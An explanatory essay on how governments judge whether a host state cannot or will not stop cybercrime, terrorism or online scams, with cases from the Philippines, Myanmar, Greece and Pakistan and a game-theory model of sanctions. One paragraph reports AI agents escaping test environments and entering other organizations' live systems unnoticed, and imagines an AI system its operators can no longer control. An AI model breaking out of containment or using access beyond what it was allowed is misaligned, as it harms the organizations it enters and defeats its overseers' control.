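# How Governments Judge Whether a State Cannot Act or Is Only Pretending It Cannot

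## What outside governments have to judge, and what depends on it

A government has no police powers on another country's territory. When a criminal gang, an armed group or malicious software does harm from abroad, the victims' government (the requesting state) ordinarily has to ask the country where the activity, suspects or computers are located (the host state) to stop it. Some host states refuse outright. Others agree that the activity is intolerable but say they cannot stop it. The requesting state must then decide whether to believe them, usually with no direct way to check.

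In a hypothetical case, hospitals in one country lose access to their patient records, and investigators trace the attack to a warehouse of rented computers outside another country's capital. The hospitals' government asks the host government to shut the computers down, and the host's interior ministry replies that it cannot. This may be true if the ministry has only four officers who understand computer crime, no law lets them seize the machines, and a local governor's militia guards the road to the warehouse. But the ministry would send the same reply if the police had known the address for a year and two officers could cut the power within hours, but the warehouse's owner was sharing the profits with a deputy minister.

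A host state is unable to act if it could not carry out a specific act by a specific time, even if it tried and accepted the help on offer. The ministry with four officers is therefore unable only if it could not shut down the warehouse by Friday even with help from the requesting state's technicians and lawyers. A host is unwilling if it could carry out the act in time but chooses not to. If it then tells outsiders that it lacks the means, as the second ministry does, it is feigning inability. The answer can also differ between requests, since a state may be able to shut down a building but unable to convict anyone inside it.

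Unwilling hosts may tolerate an activity or actively protect it. A police chief who knows about the warehouse and could close it, but leaves it alone, is tolerating it, while one who warns the owner before a raid or moves the machines is protecting it.

The type of request also affects how easily a reluctant host can obstruct it. Extradition means handing a suspect over to another state for trial. Mutual legal assistance means gathering evidence for another state, such as by questioning a witness or copying a disk. Both go through courts and ministries and can take months, so the host has many chances to obstruct them, for example by losing a file. It has fewer chances when the request is to disconnect a machine or arrest someone immediately.

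Much of the recent argument over such replies concerns ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data or systems until the victim pays. Gangs increasingly copy the data too and threaten to publish or sell it (van Benthem and Radu, *Responding to Ransomware Within the Boundaries of International Law*, 2025). They need somewhere to work from, and a territory where they can operate with little risk of arrest is called a safe haven. Terrorism researchers use the term in nearly the same sense. In *Eliminating terrorist safe havens*, Arsenault and Bacon use it for a place where a group can train, recruit, raise money and communicate with limited fear of sustained pressure.

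*Combating Ransomware*, a 2021 Institute for Security and Technology plan that more than 60 experts drew up, says most ransomware criminals work from countries "unwilling or unable" to prosecute them. That phrase combines two different complaints. The plan later distinguishes between hosts that actively protect the gangs, hosts that lack the resources to stop them and hosts that do not treat the matter as a priority. By the definitions above, a government that does not treat ransomware as a priority is unwilling, though patient diplomacy may be enough to move it. Four years later, van Benthem and Radu wrote that the havens are most often unwilling to take decisive steps. In some of them, the gangs' attacks on foreign targets suit the government's own aims.

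### What follows from each verdict

If the requesting state believes the letter, it would naturally offer help. For countries that lack the means to act, the Institute for Security and Technology recommends training, capacity-building, joint police operations, and incentives for local private companies to cooperate. In the invented case, the requesting state might send a forensic team on the next flight and a lawyer to help draft an emergency order.

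If the outside government does not believe the letter, it turns to pressure. The same plan lists imposing economic and trade sanctions, restricting the host's activity in financial markets, publicly exposing its complicity, withdrawing military or other aid, and refusing visas to its citizens. Prosecutors can also indict suspects they are unlikely to arrest, which at least makes it risky for those suspects to travel abroad. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, wants the United States to create a designation for "state sponsors of cybercrime", modeled on its existing list for terrorism.

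Outside governments can also go beyond pressure and act without the host's consent, for example by breaking into the servers remotely. International law heavily restricts such action. Van Benthem and Radu argue that a state that knowingly lets its territory be used for attacks on others may itself be breaking the law, and injured states may then have a basis for countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they did not respond to an earlier wrong. What the law requires of a host depends partly on its capacity, so finding that the host could have acted is a step toward finding that it broke the law.

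Some commentators think the requesting state does not need to decide whether the other state is unable or unwilling to act. Weeks after ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line, in 2021, The Bulwark's *The Ransomware Problem Shows That Russia Is Either a Rogue State or a Failed State* argued that Moscow either condoned the attacks or did not control its own country. It said President Biden should demand the hackers in either case and promise to deal with the threat if he did not get them. This argument has some force as an account of what the victims are owed, because the hospital's records are gone in both cases. It is much weaker as a plan for getting the server farm closed, because threats work by changing what a government wants, and they do little where the government already wants to close it but cannot.

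### The two errors

A misjudgment can do serious harm when a government is deciding whether to impose sanctions. Policy makers commonly believe that sanctions can deter a state that sponsors terrorists but backfire against one that merely has them on its soil. Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues observe in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* that governments often cannot tell which kind of state they face.

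One error is to punish a state that really cannot act. *Triadic Coercion* (Pearlman and Atzili, 2018) examines seventy years of Israeli attempts to make neighboring states restrain armed groups by striking the states themselves. It concludes that this method can work only where the host government is cohesive enough to decide on a crackdown and organized enough to carry it out. Weaker states are therefore harder to coerce this way, contrary to the usual assumption.

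They compare Egypt before and after the Suez War of 1956. In the early 1950s Palestinians crossed from Egyptian-controlled territory to attack Israel, and Israel hit Egyptian state targets in return. Two successive regimes, King Farouk's and that of the officers who overthrew him, wanted the raids to stop but lacked the policing power in Gaza to stop them. After the war a much stronger Egyptian government did act, and it effectively sealed the Gaza border for a decade, as Atzili told Stacie Goddard in a 2024 interview. But President Nasser had also learned from the war that he could not win a confrontation with Israel, so some of the quiet may have come from this new motive rather than from greater policing power.

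The starker example is Lebanon in 2006, when Israel bombed the country and demanded that its government take responsibility for Hezbollah, the armed movement on its soil. During the war Dan Halutz, Israel's chief of staff, proposed to the cabinet that Israel cut Lebanon's electricity and fuel in steps until the Lebanese government complied. One minister asked whether that government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to. Halutz reportedly answered that this "is not my business." In the six years before the war, Hezbollah's attacks had killed an average of four Israelis a year. The war killed 165 Israelis, about forty years' worth at the earlier rate. Pearlman and Atzili concede that the rate might have changed without a war, but they found no sign that anyone in the Israeli leadership had made even this rough calculation.

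Punishment can also destroy the ability to comply. The Palestinian Authority, which was not a state but ran security in parts of the West Bank and Gaza, arrested about 1,200 leaders and activists of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in the mid-1990s, and their suicide bombings ceased, so it was capable of acting. When the bombings resumed in 2001, it detained suspects but soon released them, explaining that Israeli air strikes on jails put prisoners in danger. Human Rights Watch's *Erased In A Moment*, published in 2002, rejected this excuse because the danger did not explain why nobody had investigated or charged the suspects. It found that the Authority had been unwilling to use its courts when it was most able to. Meanwhile, Israel was destroying the Authority's police and security installations, and by 2002 Human Rights Watch judged its capacity to keep order "greatly diminished". A verdict of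 unwillingness was largely right in early 2001, but a year later it would have missed much of what was preventing the Authority from acting.

The opposite error is to believe a state that is protecting a group and only pretending it cannot act. This error does its damage more slowly. The group gains time to entrench itself, and the state can eventually lose the ability to remove it. Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, describe how this happened with Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks, which Pakistan's army had long supported for use against India. By 2014 the group ran a 200-acre headquarters outside Lahore, along with schools, ambulances and blood banks, and raised some of its own money in the Gulf and Europe. Arsenault and Bacon judged that Pakistan had once been able to remove the group but no longer could, at least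 not by military force alone.

Trusting a state that protects a terrorist group may also mean paying that state. Bapat (2011), in *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, uses a formal model to argue that a host has little incentive to hasten the end of a terrorist campaign if military aid flows only while the campaign lasts. Kim, Li and Sandler (2021), in *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid, and Moral Hazard*, found that groups lasted longer in countries receiving such aid, whether it came from the United States or another major donor. The estimated increase in a group's average life ran from 30 to 128 percent, depending on the donor and the comparison. This pattern across many countries does not prove that any particular host is acting in bad faith, but it does suggest that giving aid is not a safe default when the requesting state is unsure whether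 the host is able to act. Arsenault and Bacon would make aid to hosts that are both weak and complicit conditional on visible steps, such as prosecutions or new laws.

### Why the host knows and the outsider does not

In the invented case, the interior minister can find out within hours whether the letter is true, because the ministry knows how many officers it has, what orders they received and who telephoned to have the raid called off. The requesting state has only the letter, the continuing attacks and whatever its spies and the press find. Its informants may be wrong, and the host has good reason to hide the best evidence. The host could also easily write the same letter if it were false. Arsenault and Bacon observe that governments disguise permissive policies as a lack of capacity in order to escape international censure.

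Tolerance is particularly hard to document because it consists of doing nothing. Active protection may leave evidence such as payments, warnings and forged papers, but a government can tolerate something without issuing an order. To outsiders, a government that chooses not to act looks much like one whose police have no fuel for their cars.

General measures of a state's strength do not settle the matter either, because a government may control the capital but have little reach in a border province, or be able to crush one group but not another. Arsenault and Bacon therefore insist on judging capacity against the particular group in the particular place. They want intent judged just as specifically, because a government can fight one armed group while sheltering another nearby. They say this requires deep knowledge of the country's history, enemies and view of its own security, which few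 requesting states will have readily available for every country from which an attack might come.

The host government's advantage in information has limits. Ministries keep secrets from one another, and the diplomat who signs a letter saying the state cannot act may believe it while an intelligence service guards the warehouse. A government also knows more about its own orders and resources than about what is running on privately owned computers within its borders.

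That last gap matters more now that AI systems can break into computers by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three other organizations during tests, and that the two organizations the company managed to reach had not noticed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside the test environment. In an AI emergency, such a system would be doing serious harm and its operators would have lost control of it, so others would have to act within hours or days. If the system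 were running in a data center abroad and the host state said it could not act, the requesting state would have to decide whether to believe it before most of the usual evidence could arrive.

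## What makes a state unable, and what makes it unwilling

Lawyers who write about armed groups usually treat inability as a condition of the whole state. Motoyoshi, in *The Legal Framework of the 'Unwilling or Unable' Theory*, starts from two short definitions by the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese. A state is unwilling if it acquiesces in terrorists taking refuge on its territory and uses no coercion to prevent or punish their acts. It is unable if armed groups operate on its territory and it cannot exercise control over them. (The International Criminal Court has a different pair of definitions, built around trials.)

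These definitions are too broad for most requests. A government that cannot control a group may still be able to do the one thing the requesting state needs, such as arresting the group's treasurer at the airport.

Governments can more usefully judge inability against a particular act, deadline and offer of help, as with the warehouse outside the capital. If the ministry there lacks only technicians, and the hospitals' government offers some who could arrive in time, the ministry is no longer unable to act. It may have good reasons for keeping foreign officers out of its networks, but turning the technicians away is a choice. The requesting state therefore has some influence over the judgment, because it will find more hosts that truly cannot act if it offers no help.

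### Five kinds of inability

A state may be unable to act because it has no law to apply. On May 4, 2000, a computer worm began spreading from the Philippines in e-mails with the subject line "I LOVE YOU". When a recipient opened the attachment, the worm damaged files and mailed itself to everyone in the recipient's address book. *Country Report on Cybercrime*, which Sosa wrote when he headed a Philippine police division for transnational crime, gives damage estimates of $5.5 billion to $10 billion. Internet providers traced the worm to a telephone line in a Manila apartment, and Onel de Guzman, a former computing student, became a suspect. He later said he might have released the worm by accident.

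The Philippines had no law against computer crime when the Love Bug worm appeared in 2000. A justice department official told reporters that the nearest offense was malicious mischief (The Philippine Star's *'Love Bug' hackers fall*, 2000). Investigators then tried a 1998 law on the fraudulent use of credit cards and passwords, which carried up to 20 years in prison, but the department's chief lawyer ruled that it did not cover hacking (Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules*). Investigators spent more than a month looking for charges that would fit, and in August prosecutors dismissed the charges investigators had found (CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*). Extradition to the United States was not possible either, because the treaty between the two countries requires that an act be punishable by at least a year in prison in both (Lawphil's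 *Extradition Treaty with the Philippines*). The president signed a law against hacking and viruses on June 14, less than six weeks after the worm appeared, but prosecutors could not apply it retroactively.

The Philippines took other steps in the first few days. On the Saturday, two days after the release, a Manila internet provider gave the FBI logs of messages sent to the worm's creator. On the Monday, 16 Philippine agents raided the apartment, accompanied by three US embassy representatives. The two Philippine internet accounts connected with the worm had gone out of service days earlier. A security researcher told Congress that this took a few hours, News On 6 reported, while testimony from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put it early on the Friday. The Philippines could therefore search a home and supply evidence within days, although it could neither convict the suspect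 nor hand him over. An American official who asked only whether the country could deal with the worm would have learned very little from a yes or a no.

Loss of territory is a more familiar kind of inability. Along Myanmar's border with Thailand, criminal networks run compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people around the world online. One of the largest hubs is Shwe Kokko, the headquarters of the Karen National Army (KNA). This militia reportedly has more than 10,000 troops and has been allied with Myanmar's army since 2009 (US-ASEAN Business Council's *OFAC Sanctions Karen National Army and Saw Chit Thu*).

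For years the military government largely stayed out of the matter and said it had limited authority in remote border areas. Myanmar Digital News, which presents the government's case, blames the Karen National Union, a rebel group at war with the army. It says the rebels and their allies seized a town and part of the main highway in April 2024, and that builders put up some of the compounds while government forces were absent. It also says such crimes cannot happen in stable areas that the government runs directly.

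The fighting was real, and the army probably could not have raided some of the compounds for part of that period. But the KNA was on the army's side. It had been a border guard force under the military, and the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations* describes the two as still cooperating in September 2024.

In November 2025 the United States announced a "strike force" against the scam compounds. According to Reuters' *Global pressure forces Myanmar junta to crack down on scam centres* (2025), army officers met members of the KNA that Sunday and passed on an order from the junta's leader to suppress the compounds at once. Soldiers and militiamen had begun operations by Tuesday. By Friday, state media were reporting more than 180 demolished buildings and over 1,000 detained foreigners.

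The army might well have been unable to storm Shwe Kokko against the militia's resistance, but it could give its ally an order, and that order produced visible results in two days. This does not prove that the same order would have worked in 2023. The army had retaken the highway only that autumn, and a junta spokesman said it was operating only in parts of the area "that we can secure" (Eleven Media's *NDSC says territory clearing underway as online scam eradication efforts intensify* (2025)). The KNA, by then under American sanctions, said that it had led the operation and that the army had merely joined in. Demolishing buildings was also easier than arresting the people behind them. The junta had still taken no action against the militia's leader, Saw Chit Thu, according to The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar Junta Briefs Diplomats on Scam Hub Demolition Amid Growing Skepticism*.

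A state can also have the necessary laws and control its territory but lack the technical means to act. Some years after the ILOVEYOU case, the Philippines had a law against hacking and a police laboratory for examining computers, but Sosa reports that most officers had no proper training in digital evidence. The country's first emergency team for computer attacks could not afford permanent staff, so volunteers gave advice by e-mail and telephone. Sosa's own division received 2,624 computer crime cases in its first years, not all of which needed a forensic examination, and its examiners carried out 195 examinations between 2004 and 2007. A foreign request to search forty servers by the weekend would have overwhelmed the division.

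Outside specialists can often make up for this kind of inability quickly, by flying in or working remotely. Some gaps take much longer to fill, such as when the records those specialists need were never kept. *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman, 2005) notes that before September 2001 Saudi Arabia had no system of financial regulation and did not oversee its charities. Because it did not tax its citizens, it often had not collected even basic financial data.

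Sometimes a government gives the right order but its own people do not carry it out. By November 2026, Myanmar's state media were reporting that demolition teams had destroyed 90 percent of the six-story buildings used for fraud and gambling in Shwe Kokko. Meanwhile, the gangs were leaving by road for Payathonzu, a border town well to the south. DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026) describes soldiers from the army and two allied militias letting them through three checkpoints, reportedly for at least 100,000 baht (about $3,000) per Chinese national. If the generals want the gangs gone but cannot stop their own soldiers from selling them passage, the government is unable to carry out its policy.

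That condition may well not hold. Residents quoted in Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar's Myawaddy Despite Junta's Staged Crackdowns* dismissed an earlier round of demolitions as theater that protected the army's and the militia's profits. Disobedience should count as inability only where superiors have followed up on their orders and tried to overcome it, for instance by sending inspectors or replacing a commander.

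The last kind of inability is a lack of time. In less than four hours, the ILOVEYOU worm became the most destructive computer virus up to that point, according to the researcher who testified to Congress. No police force could have found its author and obtained a warrant in that time, and arresting him would not have removed the copies already in people's mailboxes.

Time also ran short for the slower job of securing evidence. Police were watching the apartment by Saturday (Digital Journal), but the head of the National Bureau of Investigation said that day that no judge was available (Buan (2000), in *Philippine Police Wait for 'Love Bug' Warrant*). When the agents went in on Monday, they found cables and cut telephone wires but no computer. Without a judge on weekend duty, the Philippines was unable to search the apartment by Saturday but able to do it by Monday. The choice of deadline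 can therefore decide whether a state is judged unable. A deadline set out of impatience can make almost any host look incapable, so the requesting state should base its deadline on the harm it is trying to prevent.

### Degrees of unwillingness

Byman (2005) studied governments that help terrorists by doing nothing. He defines passive support as knowingly allowing a group to raise money, recruit or take refuge, while giving it no direct help. He excludes governments that fight a group and fail, as Spain did with Basque separatists, and governments that do not know what is going on, as in Indonesia before 2001. He also excludes states such as Somalia that want to act but are far too weak. The remaining governments range from those that know about a group and could crush it to those that misjudge the threat or deliberately avoid building the means to meet it. Byman (2012), in *Passive sponsors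 of terrorism*, writes of "gradations of culpability". If active help is included, unwillingness has four rough degrees: indifference, tolerance, protection and direction.

An indifferent government has never thought the activity worth its attention. One of Byman's examples is the United States, where supporters of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) raised money and bought guns for its campaign against British rule in Northern Ireland. The IRA posed no direct threat to Americans, and for part of the 1970s the FBI ignored its activities. Because an indifferent host has not chosen to support the group, persuading it to act may only require convincing a senior official that the matter is important. Prime Minister Thatcher did this in the 1980s by repeatedly raising the issue of the IRA with Washington. American authorities broke up several gun-running rings, and by the mid-1980s large-scale arms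 buying had collapsed.

A government must know about a group to tolerate it. The US government regarded NORAID, an Irish-American fundraising committee, as a front for the IRA. Its agents watched the committee and visiting IRA officers but seldom interfered. Until Libya began supplying the IRA in the late 1980s, perhaps 80 percent of the IRA's weapons came from the United States. Byman finds that governments tolerate such groups for three reasons, often in combination: the public sympathizes with the cause, the group does not seem to threaten the host, and the government loses little by not acting. None of these reasons involves wishing harm on the victims. Officials often tolerate lawbreaking in ordinary politics too. The political scientist Alisha Holland has studied officials who leave laws unenforced because enforcement would lose them votes.

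Myanmar's junta seems to at least tolerate some of the country's scam compounds. A political party member told SHAN (2026), a news agency covering Myanmar's Shan State, that compounds there were operating openly in junta-held territory, about ten miles from an army command headquarters. If this is true, the government's claim that such crimes cannot happen where it rules directly is false, and the loss of territory, which it blames for compounds elsewhere, does not explain these.

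A protector takes steps to keep the activity going. The U.S. Treasury accuses the KNA of leasing land to criminal groups, selling the utilities that power the compounds and posting guards at them. When pressure on Shwe Kokko grew in 2026, the militia provided armed escorts for operators moving out, residents and officials said in Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*. The KNA denies protecting the gangs. If the accusations are true, the militia is a protector, but whether Myanmar's government is one too depends on how far the army controls the militia and whether senior officers share in the money.

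At the far end, the state directs the activity. Byman cites Iran, which armed, trained and organized Hezbollah in Lebanon and at times told it what to do. Motoyoshi explains that international law can treat a group's conduct as the state's own when the group acts on the state's instructions or under its control. Asking the state to stop the activity then means asking it to change its own policy, and a claim that it cannot is very hard to believe. The claim might still be true if the state has lost control of a group it built up, as Pakistan may have with Lashkar-e-Tayyiba.

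Pakistan's position on this scale varied from group to group. After the September 11 attacks, it helped the United States capture senior figures in al-Qaeda. In 2002 it banned several groups that fought India in Kashmir, but some re-formed under new names. Lashkar's leader was still speaking in public when Byman wrote.

### Hard cases

A state can be unable to act because it chose never to build the capacity, as in Greece. From 1975 to 2002 a small Marxist group called November 17 carried out more than 100 attacks there and murdered at least 23 people. For nearly all that time the police caught no members. They were short of training and equipment, and often failed to examine good forensic evidence carefully. Byman argues that this weakness was deliberate. A military dictatorship had used the security services to crush dissent until 1974, and afterward many Greeks feared a strong police force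 more than they feared the group. Parliament passed anti-terrorism laws in 1978 and 1990, and the socialist party PASOK abolished both. Byman concludes that the government was "neither able nor willing" to make a concerted effort.

Greece was both unable and unwilling, because the two judgments concern different acts. It could not have arrested the gunmen within a week. It could have trained and funded a competent squad over several years, but was unwilling to. A requesting state with an urgent problem should therefore treat such a host as unable and send help, since threats cannot quickly produce detectives. Over a longer period, it should treat the host as unwilling and apply pressure. Pressure eventually worked in Greece. The United States and other governments warned that terrorism could endanger the 2004 Athens Olympics, and the Greek government became more aggressive. When a November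 17 bombing went wrong in 2002, the security services followed it up competently, and most of the group was soon on trial.

Whether a state is classed as unable or unwilling is a poor guide to how much it is to blame. Greeks had a serious reason to keep their police weak, and a poor country that spends its money on clinics instead has a better one. The Philippines also lacked a law it needed in May 2000, but it passed one within weeks of discovering the gap, which is good evidence that nobody had been keeping the gap open on purpose.

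Some governments avoid finding out. Before September 2001, Saudi Arabia often did not respond when the United States asked about charities linked to al-Qaeda. A government cannot be said to tolerate an activity it does not know about, but ignorance is no longer an excuse once someone has given it a name and an address. It should then be judged on whether it investigates. Almost any state can send an inspector or ask a bank for an account history, so a host that ignores a specific tip is unwilling to investigate, even if it could not have stopped what it would have found. A host that does nothing about a vague request, however, may have too little to work with. Byman notes that, according to the official commission on the September 11 attacks, American officials often gave the Saudis too little information to act on and often did not treat the matter as a priority themselves.

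Another hard case is a state whose law forbids extradition but allows a trial at home. Many constitutions bar the government from handing over its own citizens. In the IRA cases, the obstacle was a rule exempting political offenses, which an American judge relied on to refuse the extradition of a man who had killed a British soldier. A government bound by such a rule is unable to extradite in the near term, so its refusal does not show that it is sheltering the suspect. But if its courts could try the suspect and the requesting state offers the evidence, a government that declines to prosecute is unwilling.

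Greece did worse in 1988, when it let a Palestinian whom Italy wanted for terrorism leave for Libya, the country of his choice, where neither Italian nor Greek courts could reach him. In De Guzman's case, the Philippines was unable to act, because it could neither extradite him nor convict him at home. A legal bar can also become a choice over time, since governments can change the law. In 1986, after pressure from Thatcher, President Reagan helped push a treaty with Britain through the Senate that stopped suspects from passing off violent acts as political offenses.

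A government that fears a coup is harder to classify as unable or unwilling. Pervez Musharraf, who ruled Pakistan after the September 11 attacks, survived repeated assassination attempts. Byman describes his government as extremely weak at home and anxious not to alienate Islamist groups or look like an American puppet to military figures. A senior US intelligence official quoted by Byman expected Musharraf to send troops into the tribal areas to placate Washington, but predicted that they would always arrive a little too late to catch anyone important.

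A government that fears a coup is unable to make an arrest if its soldiers would mutiny on receiving the order. If they would obey, but the government might fall a month later, it is able to act and unwilling to take the risk. By this standard, most governments that plead fear of a coup are unwilling. That may seem harsh, since few people would call a shopkeeper unwilling to testify against a gang that had threatened to kill him, but the classification is useful because it identifies what outsiders can change. Several of the governments in Byman's study had little sympathy for the terrorists but feared a backlash at home, and they acted only when that fear had shrunk. Quiet cooperation may help such a host more than public demands, which make it look more like a puppet. Pakistan's army was also short of helicopters and poorly trained for mountain fighting, so even a president with no fear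 of a backlash could not have done everything Washington wanted.

In a divided state, some officials try to act while others obstruct them. Byman reports that sympathy for November 17 was so strong among working-level staff in many Greek bureaucracies that police operations risked exposure. Corruption can have the same effect, and it helped wreck joint raids on cybercriminals planned for Ukraine and Russia in 2010. Such division goes further than ordinary disobedience, where leaders agree on what they want but fail to get it, because the obstructers may have powerful patrons or the leaders themselves may be split.

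The distinction between "unable" and "unwilling" fails when officials disagree, because both terms imply a government with a single will. If a president wants the arrests and the officers on the border do not, there is no true answer to whether the country is willing. The requesting state can still ask who controls the act it needs, and whether anyone above that person could overrule or replace them in time. If the head of government could do so and does not, the government is unwilling, because the obstruction is now its own choice. If nobody could, the government is unable, even though part of the state is protecting the offenders. In that case, sanctions on the whole country would hurt officials who are trying to help, and aid might reach officials who are not.

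The requesting state can sometimes bypass the people obstructing it. The FBI got the logs for its ILOVEYOU investigation from a private internet provider. Similarly, a sympathetic prosecutor may help when the interior ministry would leak the request.

A government can also stage a division by leaving the people who obstruct it in place and using them as an excuse. Myanmar's government could be truly divided or staging it. In 2026 its army was demolishing scam compounds while some of its soldiers at checkpoints reportedly took money to let the occupants out. The junta's leader had got the KNA militia to act within two days in November 2025, so he had some influence over it. But his order coincided with pressure from Washington and Beijing, and the militia may have obeyed only as far as suited it. Leaving the soldiers at their posts would suggest that the leader is staging the division, since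 he would have good reason to punish them if he wanted the gangs gone.

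## Why a state would pretend to be unable

Governments usually dislike admitting weakness because it emboldens their rivals and worries investors. But they have a reason to admit it, or fake it, when foreigners want them to stop an activity on their territory. Outsiders tend to send trainers and money to a government that cannot stop the activity, and to threaten one that refuses to. If a deputy minister takes a share of the profits from the activity, claiming that the government cannot stop it protects those profits and may also bring the ministry aid, such as new police cars.

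Governments also plead weakness to their own citizens. Randeria (2003), in *Between cunning states and unaccountable international institutions*, calls governments "cunning states" when they exploit their apparent weakness to avoid answering for their choices. One of her examples is India in the late 1990s, when World Trade Organization (WTO) rules required it to give new plant varieties legal protection and farmers' groups feared becoming dependent on seed companies. According to Randeria, the government presented itself as powerless and blamed the WTO for the resulting legislation. Yet the rules let each country design its own system, and the Indian organization Gene Campaign was urging the government to write one that protected farmers.

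Randeria argues that India was not simply weak, because it turned down other demands from abroad. It had not made the rupee fully convertible, and it cited national sovereignty when it refused to let a World Bank panel investigate Indian citizens' complaints about Bank projects. She contrasts India with Bangladesh and Benin, which she considers really weak. The seed example is less clear-cut than she suggests, since the law India passed in 2001 did let farmers save, exchange and sell seed. WTO rules had also forced India to start granting patents on products as well as processes, so its claim to be powerless was partly true. That made the claim harder to refute than a pure invention, and most states that claim to be unable to act can point to something they really lack.

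### A game with two kinds of state

Bapat and colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when a state benefits from pretending it cannot act. Their game has a government under attack, a terrorist group and the foreign state the group operates from. The government does not know whether that state is a sponsor or a friendly host (Bapat and colleagues just write "host"). A sponsor wants the group to win and decides whether the group attacks. A friendly host wants the government to win but does not control the group, which decides for itself whether to attack.

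The government sees the attack but not who ordered it. It then either imposes sanctions on the foreign state or keeps trading with it, and the group wins or loses its campaign. The foreign state makes no statement in this game. A sponsor and a friendly host would both deny involvement, so the government would learn nothing from a denial. A sponsor can pass for a friendly host as long as an independent group might have carried out the same attack.

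If no state interferes, the group wins with probability p. The foreign state's capacity, b, runs from 1 for a very weak state to 2 for a rich and powerful one. A sponsor raises the group's chance to bp, at a cost to itself of k. A friendly host lowers it to p/b by closing camps, policing the border and monitoring finances. Sanctions weaken both kinds of state, which cuts a sponsored group's chance to (b−1)p but raises it to p/(b−1) on a friendly host's territory, because the host has less to spend on fighting the group. Sanctions also cost the government bφ in lost trade, where φ is the size of the economic relationship. The government values winning at 1 and losing at 0.

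Bapat and colleagues set p at 0.3, φ at 0.18 and k at 0.35 to graph how the outcome changes with the foreign state's capacity. These values do not come from any real conflict.

When b is below k/p, or about 1.17, a state loses more than it gains by sponsoring a group. A state with b = 1.1 would give up 0.35 for a 33 percent chance that the group wins a prize worth 1, an expected gain of only 0.33. The government can therefore assume that a state this weak is a friendly host, and it imposes no sanctions. Bapat and colleagues apply this reasoning to the Democratic Republic of the Congo under Joseph Kabila. They think his government probably was not sponsoring the Hutu militias that fought Rwanda, because it controlled too little of its own territory to disarm them.

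When b is above p/φ, or about 1.67, the government can tell that it is facing a sponsor but does nothing. A friendly host that strong would reduce the group's chances so much that the group would not attack, so an attack reveals that the host is a sponsor. But sanctions on a sponsor always lower the group's chance by p, which is 0.3 here, and at b = 1.8 the government would lose more than that, 0.32, in trade. Bapat and colleagues give Saudi Arabia in the 1990s as an example. The United States suspected it of supporting al-Qaeda through charities, but sanctions might have raised American gasoline prices and interest rates.

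Between 1.17 and 1.67, the government cannot tell a sponsor from a friendly host, and a sponsor gains by passing for one. The government does best to impose sanctions after an attack only some of the time, so that a sponsor cannot count on escaping them. If it always imposed sanctions, sponsors would stop attacking because they would lose more than they gained. Every remaining attack would then come from a friendly host's territory, where sanctions do harm. If it never imposed them, sponsors would attack freely. But even occasional sanctions have a drawback, because an independent group may attack in the hope of provoking sanctions that weaken its host.

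The stakes are very uneven. With b = 1.4, they look like this:

| Kind of state | Group's chance without sanctions | Group's chance with sanctions | Government's lost trade | Net effect of sanctions on the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 42% | 12% | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Friendly host | 21% | 75% | 0.25 | −0.79 |

In general, sanctions on a sponsor gain the government p − bφ, and sanctions on a friendly host cost it p/(b(b−1)) + bφ. If Q is the probability that the state is a sponsor, sanctions break even when

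Q(p − bφ) = (1 − Q)[p/(b(b−1)) + bφ].

Solving this for Q gives the threshold

Q* = [p + (b−1)b²φ] / [p(1 − b + b²)],

which is about 0.94 at b = 1.4. The government should therefore leave the state alone unless it is at least 94 percent sure that it is a sponsor, because mistaken sanctions cost about 16 times as much as correct ones gain. A sponsor does not have to convince anyone of its innocence. It only has to keep alive a doubt of about 6 percent.

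Even a government that starts out more than 94 percent sure that a state sponsors a group will impose sanctions after only about 15 percent of attacks. A sponsor under such heavy suspicion attacks less often, so an attack makes it somewhat more likely that the group acted alone. A less suspicious government will impose sanctions after about 7 percent of attacks if the group's loss from fighting is 0.25.

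The 94 percent figure is unsuitable as a working standard for officials because it rests on some extreme assumptions. The table gives a group on a sanctioned friendly host's territory a 75 percent chance of winning, compared with 30 percent if the host had done nothing. Below b = 1.3, the formula puts the chance under sanctions above 100 percent. The figure also assumes that the government loses more from sanctions than the foreign state does, which is hard to believe of American sanctions on a small economy. But the threshold at b = 1.4 would still be 64 percent if the government lost no trade from sanctions. A guilty state can benefit from doubt as long as punishing an innocent state helps the attackers.

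### The test on American sanctions

If the model is right, sanctions should fall mainly on states of middling capacity. Bapat and colleagues tested this on American sanctions from 1970 to 2005. They took 85 countries where terrorists had attacked American interests, excluding NATO allies and major powers, and recorded whether the United States imposed sanctions on each country in each year. The data covered 3,725 country-years and included 164 impositions. They then used a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the odds of sanctions varied with capacity, allowing for other influences such as population, type of government, trade, civil war and the number of attacks.

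The model included both capacity and its square to detect a rise followed by a fall. A positive coefficient on capacity and a negative one on its square would produce that shape. This pattern appeared with four measures of capacity, two using income per person and two using an index of how well a government can mobilize its population.

| Measure of capacity | Coefficient | Coefficient on the square |
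|---|---|---|
| Income per person, in thousands of dollars | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Logarithm of income per person | 2.02 | −0.10 |
| Political reach, first version | 9.03 | −4.21 |
| Political reach, second version | 38.60 | −19.03 |

All eight coefficients were statistically significant, though in the logarithmic version the estimates for the richest states were imprecise. (The measures use different scales, so a larger coefficient does not mean a stronger effect.)

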